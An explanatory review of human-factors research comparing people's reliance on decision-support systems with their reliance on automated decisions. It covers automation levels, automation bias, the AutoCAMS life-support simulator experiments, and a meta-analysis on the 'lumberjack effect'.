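# Human Reliance on Automated Decisions Compared with Decision Support

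## From advice to automatic action: the terms and how reliance is measured

Computers take part in human decisions in two main ways. A *decision-support* system supplies information, options or a recommendation, but a person chooses and acts, as when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis or a judge reads a risk score. An *automated decision* is a choice that a system makes and carries out, whether or not someone can stop or reverse it, as when a bank's software declines a card payment. The boundary is not firm, since changing a setting can often switch the same software from one role to the other. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began by studying aircraft cockpits and industrial plants. They asked how much people depend on such systems, when they step in, and whether stepping in improves the result. The same questions now come up in shops,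 courts and software teams.

### From a sales report to an order already placed

A grocery manager has to decide each evening how many cases of yoghurt to order. An order that is too small leaves the shelf empty by Saturday, while the surplus from one that is too large passes its date. The simplest version of the shop's software reports what sold, what is left and when it expires. A fuller version lists options, such as 10, 14 or 18 cases, with the likely waste and shortfall for each. The software could also recommend a single order of 14 cases and leave the manager to place it. With more automation, it could send that order at eight o'clock unless the manager vetoes it first, or simply place the order and notify the manager the next morning.

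Up to the single recommendation, this is decision support. Once the order goes out without the manager, it is an automated decision, even if the manager keeps the *final say*, the authority to decide whether the system's output takes effect. In practice, if the manager does nothing, the store gets no yoghurt when the system only recommends an order, but 14 cases when the system places the order unless the manager vetoes it.

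*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, whose operators could move a mechanical arm by hand or leave part of the job to a computer. Its ten levels of automation became the standard scale. Their best-known wording, with examples from a grocery shop added, is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | In the shop |
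|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The manager counts cartons and phones the supplier |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Every order size the supplier accepts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | 10, 14 or 18 cases |
| 4 | Suggests one | 14 cases |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The manager taps "approve" and the order goes |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | The order goes at eight unless the manager stops it |
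| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A notice arrives next morning |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The manager can look the order up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it | A notice arrives only for unusual orders |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person | The yoghurt arrives |

Level 5 is hard to classify. It belongs with decision support because nothing happens until the manager taps the button, but a manager who taps it every evening without reading is barely making a choice.

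The sales report also has no obvious place on the ladder, which mostly grades how a choice is made and who carries it out. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed this by dividing a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and acting. In the shop, these stages are counting sales at the till, forecasting weekend sales, deciding the size of the order, and sending it to the supplier. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. For example, a manager might use a fully automatic forecast to work out an order on paper, or a handwritten stock count might trigger an automatic order.

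The *degree of automation* is how much of the whole task the system does, from gathering information to acting. A system has a higher degree than another if it does at least as much at every stage and more at one. But a shop with excellent forecasts and manual ordering cannot be ranked against one with crude forecasts and automatic ordering unless someone first decides how to weigh forecasting against ordering. The stages also matter for reliance, because pooled experiments suggest that the risks rise once a system selects actions. Parasuraman and colleagues started from the idea that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

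*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes a new scale for AI agents, meaning software built on AI models that takes actions such as browsing the web or editing code. Its five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. If the manager were an operator, an ordering agent would help only on request. If the manager were a consultant, the agent would plan the week's orders itself and ask about preferences along the way, and the manager might be unable to edit an order directly and have to request changes by message.

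The essay's central claim is that the level is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every order, or let a crude one run unattended on a narrow job. This seems right, so a fair comparison of support with automation has to hold the quality of the software fixed. Otherwise, people may appear to rely more on the automatic version because its software is better.

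### Relying, overriding, checking

*Reliance* means acting on the software's output, either by ordering the 14 cases it recommends or by letting the automatic order stand. To *override* is to replace, stop or reverse the output, by ordering 18 cases instead, vetoing the order before eight, or cancelling it in the morning. *Verification* means checking the output against other information before accepting it, for instance by looking in the cold room. *Deference* means accepting the output without making an independent judgment. A manager who checks the cold room, arrives at 14 and accepts the order has relied on the system without deferring to it. *Analytics* are the sales data, reports and dashboards that the manager could check the output against, and a shop can keep producing them after people have stopped using them.

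*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable act. The two can differ. For example, a manager who distrusts the software may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else.

The errors that come with reliance have two standard names, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. An *omission error* is a failure to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when a manager misses a heatwave because the software did. A *commission error* is following an automated instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary indications. For example, a data error turns 14 cases into 140, and the manager approves them even though the stock figures are on the same screen.

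Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1990s, named the tendency behind both errors *automation bias*. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes the definition that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People rely on the machine's prompt, or the lack of one, instead of checking for themselves. The explanation is that people tend to put as little thought into a decision as they can, and relying on the machine takes less thought than checking.

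Jovchevski and colleagues also describe an early demonstration. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

### Eighty students and a fallible aid

People also miss events when they work without automation, so an omission in an automated setting might be an ordinary lapse of attention. Skitka tested this with 80 undergraduates and a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft's symbol passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong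 instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that every other instrument was always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The events were evidently not hard to see, and having the aid made students miss more of them. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

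Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it, because they did much better on the events it announced correctly. Automation bias can occur alongside a net gain, which is easy to miss when an experiment reports only the cases where the aid fails.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It announced events correctly 94 percent of the time, but they put the figure at about 81 percent, and their estimate for its instructions was similarly low. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Anyone who had measured only their trust would probably have expected them to be cautious.

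The joystick task may have contributed. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments and found that complacency, or lax monitoring of an automated task, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. But competing tasks can't be the only cause, because Jovchevski and colleagues point to later medical evidence of automation bias in people who had only one task.

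Jovchevski and colleagues count an error made with a machine as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A manager who follows the software's bad order, for example, must have had access to stock figures that would have exposed the mistake. The researchers call the bias weak when the person never consults the evidence, and strong when the person is aware of it but follows the machine anyway. They reserve the word "deference" for the strong form, which is narrower than its ordinary use. A better display might help someone who never looked at the evidence, but would do little for someone who looked and discounted it.

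Which of these happens seems to depend partly on how much effort it takes to find the data. In Skitka's earlier work, as Jovchevski and colleagues describe it, believing that the computer had superior judgment strongly predicted compliance when all the data were in plain view. When the data took effort to find, attention and effort mattered more than this belief.

People also err in the opposite direction. They show *algorithm aversion* when they reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. Typically, someone sees an algorithm make a mistake and stops using it, even though it still outperforms human judgment. Some experiments find that people instead prefer the algorithm's advice, so aversion, like bias, is not a fixed trait. Also, not every rejection of automation is algorithm aversion. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions a plant where operators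 switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Bainbridge took this as a sign of how much people value their own skill, which is different from thinking the controller performs badly.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose the shop's log shows that the manager let 92.5 percent of the software's orders stand. This high rate doesn't necessarily mean the manager relies on the software too much. If the software is usually right, a good judge of its output will usually accept it.

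Raees and Papangelis focus their review on this difficulty. Reliance is *appropriate* when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Counting how often people agree with the advice measures neither, because both depend on whether the advice was correct. They applied this standard to 729 search results and kept 22 studies. They excluded, among others, studies that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched their answers.

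Agreement can also be coincidence, since the manager may have been about to order 14 cases anyway. Experimenters often address this by having people answer first, then showing them the advice and asking for a final answer, and 20 of the 22 studies used a sequential design. Working shops seldom record what the manager would have ordered before seeing the advice. Automatic orders make reliance even harder to measure, because an order that stands after the veto deadline looks the same in the log whether the manager checked it carefully or never looked at it.

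### When a final say helps

Some simple arithmetic shows what one would need to know. Reduce the choice to two options, ordering tonight or waiting until tomorrow, so that anyone who overrides a wrong output automatically lands on the right one. Let *a* be the probability that the system is right, *f* the rate at which the person overrides right outputs, and *h* the rate at which the person overrides wrong ones. The final decision is right when the system was right and the person left it alone, or when the system was wrong and the person stepped in:

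final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

The system alone would score *a*, so a human final say raises accuracy only if the gain, (1 − *a*)*h*, is greater than the loss, *af*.

Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time, and the manager overrides 5 percent of its right outputs and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 decisions, the software gets 900 right, and the manager changes 45 of these to wrong ones. The software gets 100 wrong, and the manager corrects 30. That leaves 885 right decisions, an accuracy of 0.885, compared with 0.90 for the software alone. The manager can tell right outputs from wrong ones to some extent, and is six times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, but still lowers accuracy because right outputs are nine times as common. To break even, the manager would have to correct 45 of the 100 errors, an *h* of 0.45.

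With two options, overriding helps exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct. Here, 30 of the manager's 75 overrides were correct, so overriding did not help.

The same formula shows that we can learn little from an acceptance rate. The three managers below all use software that is right 90 percent of the time.

| | Right outputs overridden | Wrong outputs overridden | Outputs accepted | Final accuracy |
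|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager above | 5% | 30% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| A sharper manager | 0% | 75% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| A manager who overrides at random | 7.5% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 84.0% |

Skitka's averages allow a rough calculation of this kind. A machine that carried out the aid's prompts would have handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. The students responded correctly to 83.03 of those 88, which makes *f* about 0.06. By subtraction, they also responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which the aid failed, which makes *h* about 0.47, just above the break-even value of about 0.41. The aided students therefore beat the hypothetical machine by less than one event in a hundred. The comparison is loose, since nobody ran the aid by itself and many of the students' errors on correct prompts were probably slips or slow responses rather than deliberate overrides. Although the aided students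 clearly did better than the unaided ones, it is unclear whether they added much to the aid.

Real decisions complicate the formula. With many possible order sizes, a manager can replace a wrong order with another wrong one, so *h* has to count only the overrides that end up right. Some errors also cost more than others. If each rescued order saved twice as much as each spoiled one lost, the first manager's 30 rescues would outweigh the 45 spoiled orders, and giving the manager the final say would save money despite the lower accuracy. The calculation should also include the cost of the manager's time.

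A fairly consistent result is that the person's job gets harder as the system improves. If the software is right 99 percent of the time and the manager still overrides 5 percent of its correct outputs, the manager spoils about 50 decisions in 1,000, and even catching all 10 of the software's errors would not make up the loss.

Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to expect *h* to fall as well. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, usually watching for rare failures and taking over when they occur. But nobody can stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, and both manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use. The operator is therefore out of practice when the process behaves strangely and calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely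 need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

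## A simulated life-support system run with three kinds of aid

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, came close to a fair comparison of degrees of automation, with the quality of the software held fixed. The psychologists, from the Berlin Institute of Technology, gave 56 engineering students the same job and the same faults. Three quarters of the students had an automated aid, which gave them all the same diagnoses and differed between groups only in how much it did after the diagnosis.

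### The capsule and its faults

The students ran AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of the life-support system in a remote space capsule. Five subsystems keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits, and the operator has little to do while they work. When a valve sticks or a sensor breaks, a red master alarm comes on and a clock starts counting the seconds. The operator has to work out which of nine possible faults has occurred and pick the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator keeps the affected subsystem stable by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the operator has to continue the manual control until the right repair is complete. The operator also has two small side tasks, logging the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice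 a minute.

The students spent a first session of four and a half hours learning to diagnose and manage the faults without help, and all passed a test on it. On the second day, the experimenters divided them at random into four groups of 14. One group worked manually throughout. Another got a diagnosis with each alarm and did the rest themselves. A third got the diagnosis and a list of recommended actions, which they had to carry out. The last group got the diagnosis and the list, and once a student confirmed, the aid carried out every step, including the manual control.

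By the definitions used so far, all three aids are decision support, because no repair began until the student acted. The execution aid is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. No group had an aid that would act unless someone stopped it.

The session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. All the students worked manually in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the three blocks between. The aids diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end of the fourth block. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them to check each diagnosis before starting a repair.

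AutoCAMS hides each tank level, flow rate and graph of recent values until the operator clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. The log records what each student opened and when. Manzey and colleagues had worked out which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and moderately difficult ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions, in which the operator changes something in the system and watches how it responds, because two different faults look alike until then. The main checking score was the share of these steps that a student completed between the alarm and the first repair order. A looser score counted every reading that might have been useful.

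Clicks are much better evidence of checking than people's own reports, but a click only shows that a reading was on the screen. The person may not have taken it in, and that possibility became the most interesting part of the study.

### Where the saved seconds came from

When the aids were right, students using any of the three got close to 100 percent of the diagnoses right, compared with 91 percent in the manual group, and were faster. The execution group took 20.9 seconds on average to identify a fault, compared with 28.3 seconds for the group given only the diagnosis and 28.5 seconds for the group given recommended actions.

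That last difference is odd, since all three groups got the same diagnosis at the same moment. Manzey and colleagues conclude that the execution group accepted it more quickly, but they also report as a drawback that this group spent significantly less time checking than the diagnosis-only group. The benefit and the drawback come from nearly the same measurement, because identification time ran from the alarm to the correct repair order, checking time ran from the alarm to the first repair order, and with a correct aid the first order was almost always the correct one. Saving those seven or eight seconds was efficient unless the students skipped something that mattered, in which case it was careless. Some of the difference may reflect neither, because students with the two simpler aids had to find the repair in a menu, while the execution group only had to confirm it.

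The clicks suggest that the students mostly skipped unnecessary checks. They completed 93.5 percent of the necessary ones on average, with no decline over two hours of correct diagnoses and no overall difference between the aids. The looser score did fall over time, because the students had learned which readings they needed to verify a diagnosis and sensibly stopped opening the others.

The hardest faults were an exception, because the execution group completed significantly fewer of the necessary steps on them than the other groups did. Across all three aids, the share of necessary steps completed fell from 97.6 percent on the simplest faults to 91.1 percent on the hardest. Most students in the execution group opened the readings but left out the interventions. Manzey and colleagues note that only these students never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and suggest that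 the habit of not using them carried over into their checking. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it.

The execution group also kept the capsule in better condition. Oxygen was out of range for 103 seconds on average, compared with 143 in the diagnosis-only group and 138 in the recommended-actions group. This is unsurprising, since only the execution aid took over manual control. The execution group also reported the largest drop in workload. Their carbon dioxide logging improved as soon as they received the aid, while the other aided groups improved more slowly.

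In the fifth block, everyone went back to manual work. All three aided groups diagnosed faults about as accurately as in the first block, and more quickly. But the students who had kept controlling the system by hand had become considerably better at it, while the execution group was slightly worse than at the start. The evidence for this difference is thin, since it appeared when the researchers combined the two groups with simpler aids and compared them with the execution group. It fits Bainbridge's warning about skills that operators no longer use, although the students seem to have missed practice more than they lost a skill. Manzey and colleagues think a laboratory study may understate the problem, because real operators go without practice for months.

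Based on these results, they recommend a medium degree of automation, such as the aid with recommended actions, as a compromise. The data give a reason to leave manual control with people who may need it one day, but little reason to prefer recommended actions to a diagnosis alone. Students with the recommendations were no quicker to identify faults, had about the same trouble with oxygen, and were no better at catching the aid's mistake.

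### The nineteenth diagnosis

When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 6 of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis followed it, as did 7 of the 14 who also received recommended actions and 5 of the 14 whose aid also carried out the actions. In the manual group, which faced the same fault without a diagnosis, 13 of 14 identified it correctly. The fault was evidently not hard, and the wrong diagnosis misled people who could probably have solved it alone.

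Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors with more automation, and they summarise a 2001 flight-simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder that supported this expectation. Pilots in that study had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. A display that wrongly identified the ice made their decisions worse, and a display that also recommended a response made them worse still. In the capsule, errors did not increase with automation, and the execution group made the fewest.

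But the experiment had only 14 people in each group and one wrong diagnosis per person, so it could hardly have detected a gradient. If five of 14 people erred with one aid, 12 of 14 would have to err with another for the difference to be significant on a standard exact test. The experiment could easily miss a real difference of 20 or 30 percentage points in either direction. So the result doesn't support the claim that more automation produces more errors of this kind, but it is only weak evidence against it. A later analysis pools eighteen experiments, including this one.

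All three aids made the same mistake in the diagnosis, so the students had the same claim to judge. The experiment therefore tested whether the prospect of automatic execution made them less critical of that claim. It provides little evidence about a system that diagnoses correctly and then picks the wrong action.

The contrast with the manual group, one error in 14 against 18 in 42, is much harder to attribute to chance. Even so, the aided students did better over the whole run. They got about 18.6 of the 19 faults they faced with the aid right on average, assuming that everybody who rejected the wrong diagnosis then found the right one. The manual group got about 17.3 of the same 19 right, and the aid alone would have got 18. In terms of the earlier formula, the aided students overrode almost no right outputs and up to 57 percent of wrong ones, so giving them the final say improved accuracy.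 On the same figures, the aid would have had to be wrong about one time in five before people did better without it. That estimate is rough, because people who met that many failures would have behaved differently.

### Looking at a reading and taking it in

Of the 18 students who made the error, seven ordered the repair without opening all the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but followed it anyway. On average, the students who made the error had checked no less completely than those who avoided it.

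Students who caught the aid's error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while students who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace. The two groups had not differed in pace during the earlier faults, when the aid was right.

This suggests that people can follow a bad diagnosis in three ways. They can check incompletely and never bring up the contrary evidence on the screen. They can see the contrary evidence and discount it because they trust the computer more. Or they can look at the evidence without taking it in because their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call a version of this inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at. This third way fits neither the weak nor the strong bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish, because the person has consulted the evidence but is still unaware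 of it.

A display that makes people open every reading before they can confirm would have helped the seven students whose checks were incomplete, but not the other 11, who had already opened every reading.

Manzey and colleagues thought those 11 had probably looked at the readings without seeing what they showed. They argued that poor understanding was unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. But a student who noticed a low flow rate, assumed the aid was right anyway and moved on would also have kept up the steady pace. The researchers acknowledged that the data were not conclusive and ran a second experiment.

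This experiment had 88 new students, all using the execution aid. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes the procedure more fully. After a day of training, the students had to pass a 45-minute test of their skill at the task before they were introduced to the aid, with the usual warning to cross-check it. When the aid gave the critical wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The experimenters then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. They compared the answers with the click log to identify students who had looked at a reading but could not say what was in it.

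Eleven of the 88 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not completed their checks. The other five had checked everything, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

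Deliberate discounting therefore looks rare in this task, which is a useful finding even from 11 people. The evidence for inattention is less complete. Three of the four people who misreported their readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis would have led them to expect, when it was much too low. They may never have registered the number, they may have misread it because of the diagnosis, or they may have remembered the expected value once they had committed to a decision. Questions asked after the decision can't distinguish between these possibilities. The difference could matter to a designer, because showing the readings before the diagnosis could reduce errors caused by expectation but would do less about inattention.

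The mix of causes also varies between studies. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used an earlier version of the simulator with an aid that gave a diagnosis and recommended actions. Of 23 students, 74 percent followed a wrong diagnosis. About four fifths of those students had not fully checked the diagnosis, and only a fifth had opened everything needed to check it.

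In that experiment, students' earlier checking also predicted who would make the error. Over the first nine faults, while the aid was still right, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis opened 49 percent of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89 percent for those who later caught it. There was no comparable warning sign in the 2012 experiment, possibly because almost everyone made nearly all the necessary checks. The amount of checking is a good predictor of who will miss an error when people check unevenly, but a poor one when nearly everyone opens nearly everything. In the latter case, an organisation that logs clicks as proof of human oversight would be measuring the wrong thing.

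### After the aid has failed once

The second experiment also tested how a failure affects people's later behaviour. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid then gave all the students either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one. The experimenters told everyone to expect five blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session would end. The table compares the results with those of the first experiment.

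| Experiment | Aid | What came before the wrong diagnosis | Students who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Diagnosis only | 18 correct diagnoses | 6 of 14 |
| First | Recommended actions | 18 correct diagnoses | 7 of 14 |
| First | Execution | 18 correct diagnoses | 5 of 14 |
| Second | Execution | 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 |
| Second | Execution | 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 |
| Second | Execution | A failure, then 5 correct diagnoses | 0 of 22 |
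| Second | Execution | A failure, then 20 correct diagnoses | 2 of 22 |

Only two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail early on followed its later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues had expected a longer run of correct diagnoses in between to make people more careless, but its length had no significant effect in these few hours.

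The researchers asked the students in the two longer conditions to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Among students who had seen no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then dropped sharply after the wrong diagnosis to slightly below its starting level. Among those who had seen a failure at the start, trust fell at once and recovered slowly. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. These students did not check less as their trust recovered. They completed 97.4 percent of the necessary checks throughout, compared with 92.0 percent for the students without an early failure.

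However, an early failure has a narrow effect. Bahner and colleagues gave half of their students a training session in which the aid failed to raise the alarm for two faults out of ten. The other half were only told that failures were possible. When the aid later missed a fault, 80 percent of the students who had only been told about failures missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced them. But both groups were equally likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end, and they checked diagnoses equally little. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine to distrust and keep trusting the rest. That is reasonable,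 and it means that training has to include every kind of failure that an operator may have to catch.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. These experiments support the conclusion about instructions, since every student had heard the warning. The results on training are more encouraging. In the second experiment, experiencing a failure cut errors by about three quarters, but nobody knows how long that effect would last in a job where the next failure is two years away.

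Error rates also vary widely between experiments that used much the same simulator. With the execution aid and no earlier failure, five of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, and three of 22 did so after a similar run of correct diagnoses in the second. With recommended actions, the figure was 50 percent in 2012 and 74 percent in the 2008 study by Bahner and colleagues. It was 21 percent in another study by the same laboratory, which Manzey and colleagues cite. Sampling error accounts for some of this variation, and differences in training and in the faults may account for more. The rates differ more between studies than between the three aids, so any single figure for how often people follow a wrong automated diagnosis deserves suspicion.

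### Repairs that go ahead unless someone stops them

The execution aid in the 2012 experiments stopped just short of automating the decision, because it waited for the student's confirmation. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002), which used essentially the same task, went further. It compared three levels of help. At the low level, operators had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the medium level, they received a diagnosis and advice on recovery. At the high level, the system diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery itself. According to Manzey and colleagues, it went ahead unless the operator vetoed it.

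In a tenth of the trials, the support failed completely and operators had to find the fault without it. Their identification times worsened more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, although the researchers had expected the high level to leave people worst prepared. Records of what operators had looked at may explain why. While the automation was working, those at the high level had spent more of their time assessing the fault. Lorenz and colleagues argue that automatic recovery had freed them to do so. They conclude that a high degree of automation can improve people's grasp of a fault if the display makes the relevant information easy to sample.

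This seriously challenges the idea that people stay alert only if they keep some of the work. But freed attention can't be the whole explanation, because the 2012 execution group was relieved of the same work and did not use the time to check more. They confirmed sooner and skipped steps on the hardest faults.

Manzey and colleagues point to time pressure as an explanation. The veto version gave operators a fixed interval before the repair went ahead. Hurrying would not start the repair sooner, so it made sense to check the readings while they waited. Operators at the medium level had no such interval, and in the 2012 design every second they spent checking delayed the repair while a counter ran on the screen. Time pressure therefore differed along with the degree of automation, and strong practice effects in the 2002 data make the comparison even harder to interpret.

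If the clock is the explanation, people checked because they were forced to wait, and a designer could add a wait to a system that only recommends. An experiment could test this by having some people approve actions and others veto them, with and without a fixed delay in each group. Neither experiment did this. The 2002 failures were also complete breakdowns of support, which were presumably easy to notice, so they don't show how many operators would have let a wrong repair that was presented confidently go ahead when the interval ran out.

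## Eighteen experiments and a dispute over nuclear control rooms

The life-support experiment was too small to show whether errors rise with the degree of automation, but researchers have pooled it with others to test what they call the *lumberjack effect*. This is the claim that the more of a task a system does, the better the results are while it works and the worse they are when it fails. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is.

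The reasoning is close to Bainbridge's. An operator who chooses each repair has to know the state of the machine, while one who only watches repairs can lose track of it. Human-factors researchers use the term *situation awareness* for a person's understanding of what a system is doing and what it will do next.

If the claim is right, more automation is worthwhile only when the total gains from the many times the system works exceed the extra damage from the few times it fails.

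### Counting pairs

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) tested the claim with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate experiments. They found 18 experiments since 1990 that had compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The original papers rarely reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by each outcome, such as speed or accuracy. They treated two systems as tied on an outcome if the difference between them was not significant.

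Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Suppose an experiment compares a system that diagnoses faults, one that also recommends a repair, and one that also carries the repair out. All three break down, and people then do best after using the diagnosis system, next best after the execution system, and worst after the recommendation system. Of the three possible pairs of systems, the more automated one left people worse off in two and better off in one. Tau is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. A tau of 1 would mean that every step up in automation brought better results, and −1 that every step brought worse ones.

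Tau has to be corrected for ties. With that correction, it would be about −0.82 if people did equally well after the two simpler systems and worse after the execution system. It would have the same value if they did well after the diagnosis system and equally badly after the other two. Tau therefore shows the direction of a trend, but not its size or where along the scale performance drops.

The researchers averaged the taus across experiments:

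| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is solid. Results were better with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments and worse in only one. There is weaker evidence that it harms performance when the automation fails. In five of the nine experiments, people did worse by hand after using more automation. Three found essentially no relationship, and one found a weak relationship in the opposite direction.

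The researchers also used one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so make the weaker results look stronger. Two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.06 for the return to manual control and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The workload result is further from significance than its reported p-value of 0.056 suggests, because the published test statistic, a t of −1.284 from 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11.

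The second row of the table covers only complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. When a system kept running but gave wrong advice, the researchers counted that under situation awareness, together with direct tests of what people knew. So the figure of −0.337 is some evidence about how people lose practice and lose track of what is happening, but little evidence about whether they follow a machine that is wrong.

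### Does the trouble start with recommendations?

The researchers looked for features that might explain why only some experiments showed the trade-off. Participants' experience, the number of competing tasks and the design of the display made no visible difference, but the type of automation being compared did. In six experiments, the systems ranged from those that only gathered and analysed information to those that also selected an action. The average tau across these six was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for the return to manual control. The researchers proposed that the step from analysing information to selecting an action is a critical boundary, because people who still choose the action themselves have to think about the situation, and this prepares them to take over.

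A system that only recommends a repair has already crossed this boundary. If the proposal is right, much of the risk people associate with automatic decisions begins earlier, when a system starts making recommendations.

In Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 icing study, one of the six experiments, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for very different responses, and a pilot has little time to tell them apart. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Accurate information from either display improved their handling of the ice. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the decline was largest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Pilots with the status display still had to work out a response, which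 may have given them a chance to notice that the aircraft was not behaving as the display implied.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied how often an automated aid was right in a military command task. The 18 participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. An information aid set out the relevant facts without ranking the choices. Three decision aids instead gave a ranked list of all the options, a short list of the best, or a single recommendation. When the aid was right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When a generally reliable aid was wrong, all three decision aids reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. When a less reliable aid was wrong, accuracy fell whether the aid gave information or recommendations.

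*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation with a system in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Automating that last step reduced the pilots' attention to other work, as they responded more slowly on a monitoring task under full automation.

These experiments are better evidence for the boundary than the −0.90 figure is. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment and Rovira and colleagues' did not contribute to that figure, because both tested wrong advice rather than a return to manual work. Only two of the six experiments had a result for the return to manual control, and both came from Manzey's laboratory. In one of them, the life-support experiment, manual control suffered only in the group whose aid carried out the repairs, although the students who received recommended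 actions were also past the proposed boundary. That result suggests a boundary between recommending an action and carrying it out, one step later than the one proposed in the meta-analysis.

The boundary also emerged from a search through several possible explanations after the data were collected, which makes a chance finding more likely. The idea is plausible and a few good experiments support it, but the pooled numbers add little to that evidence.

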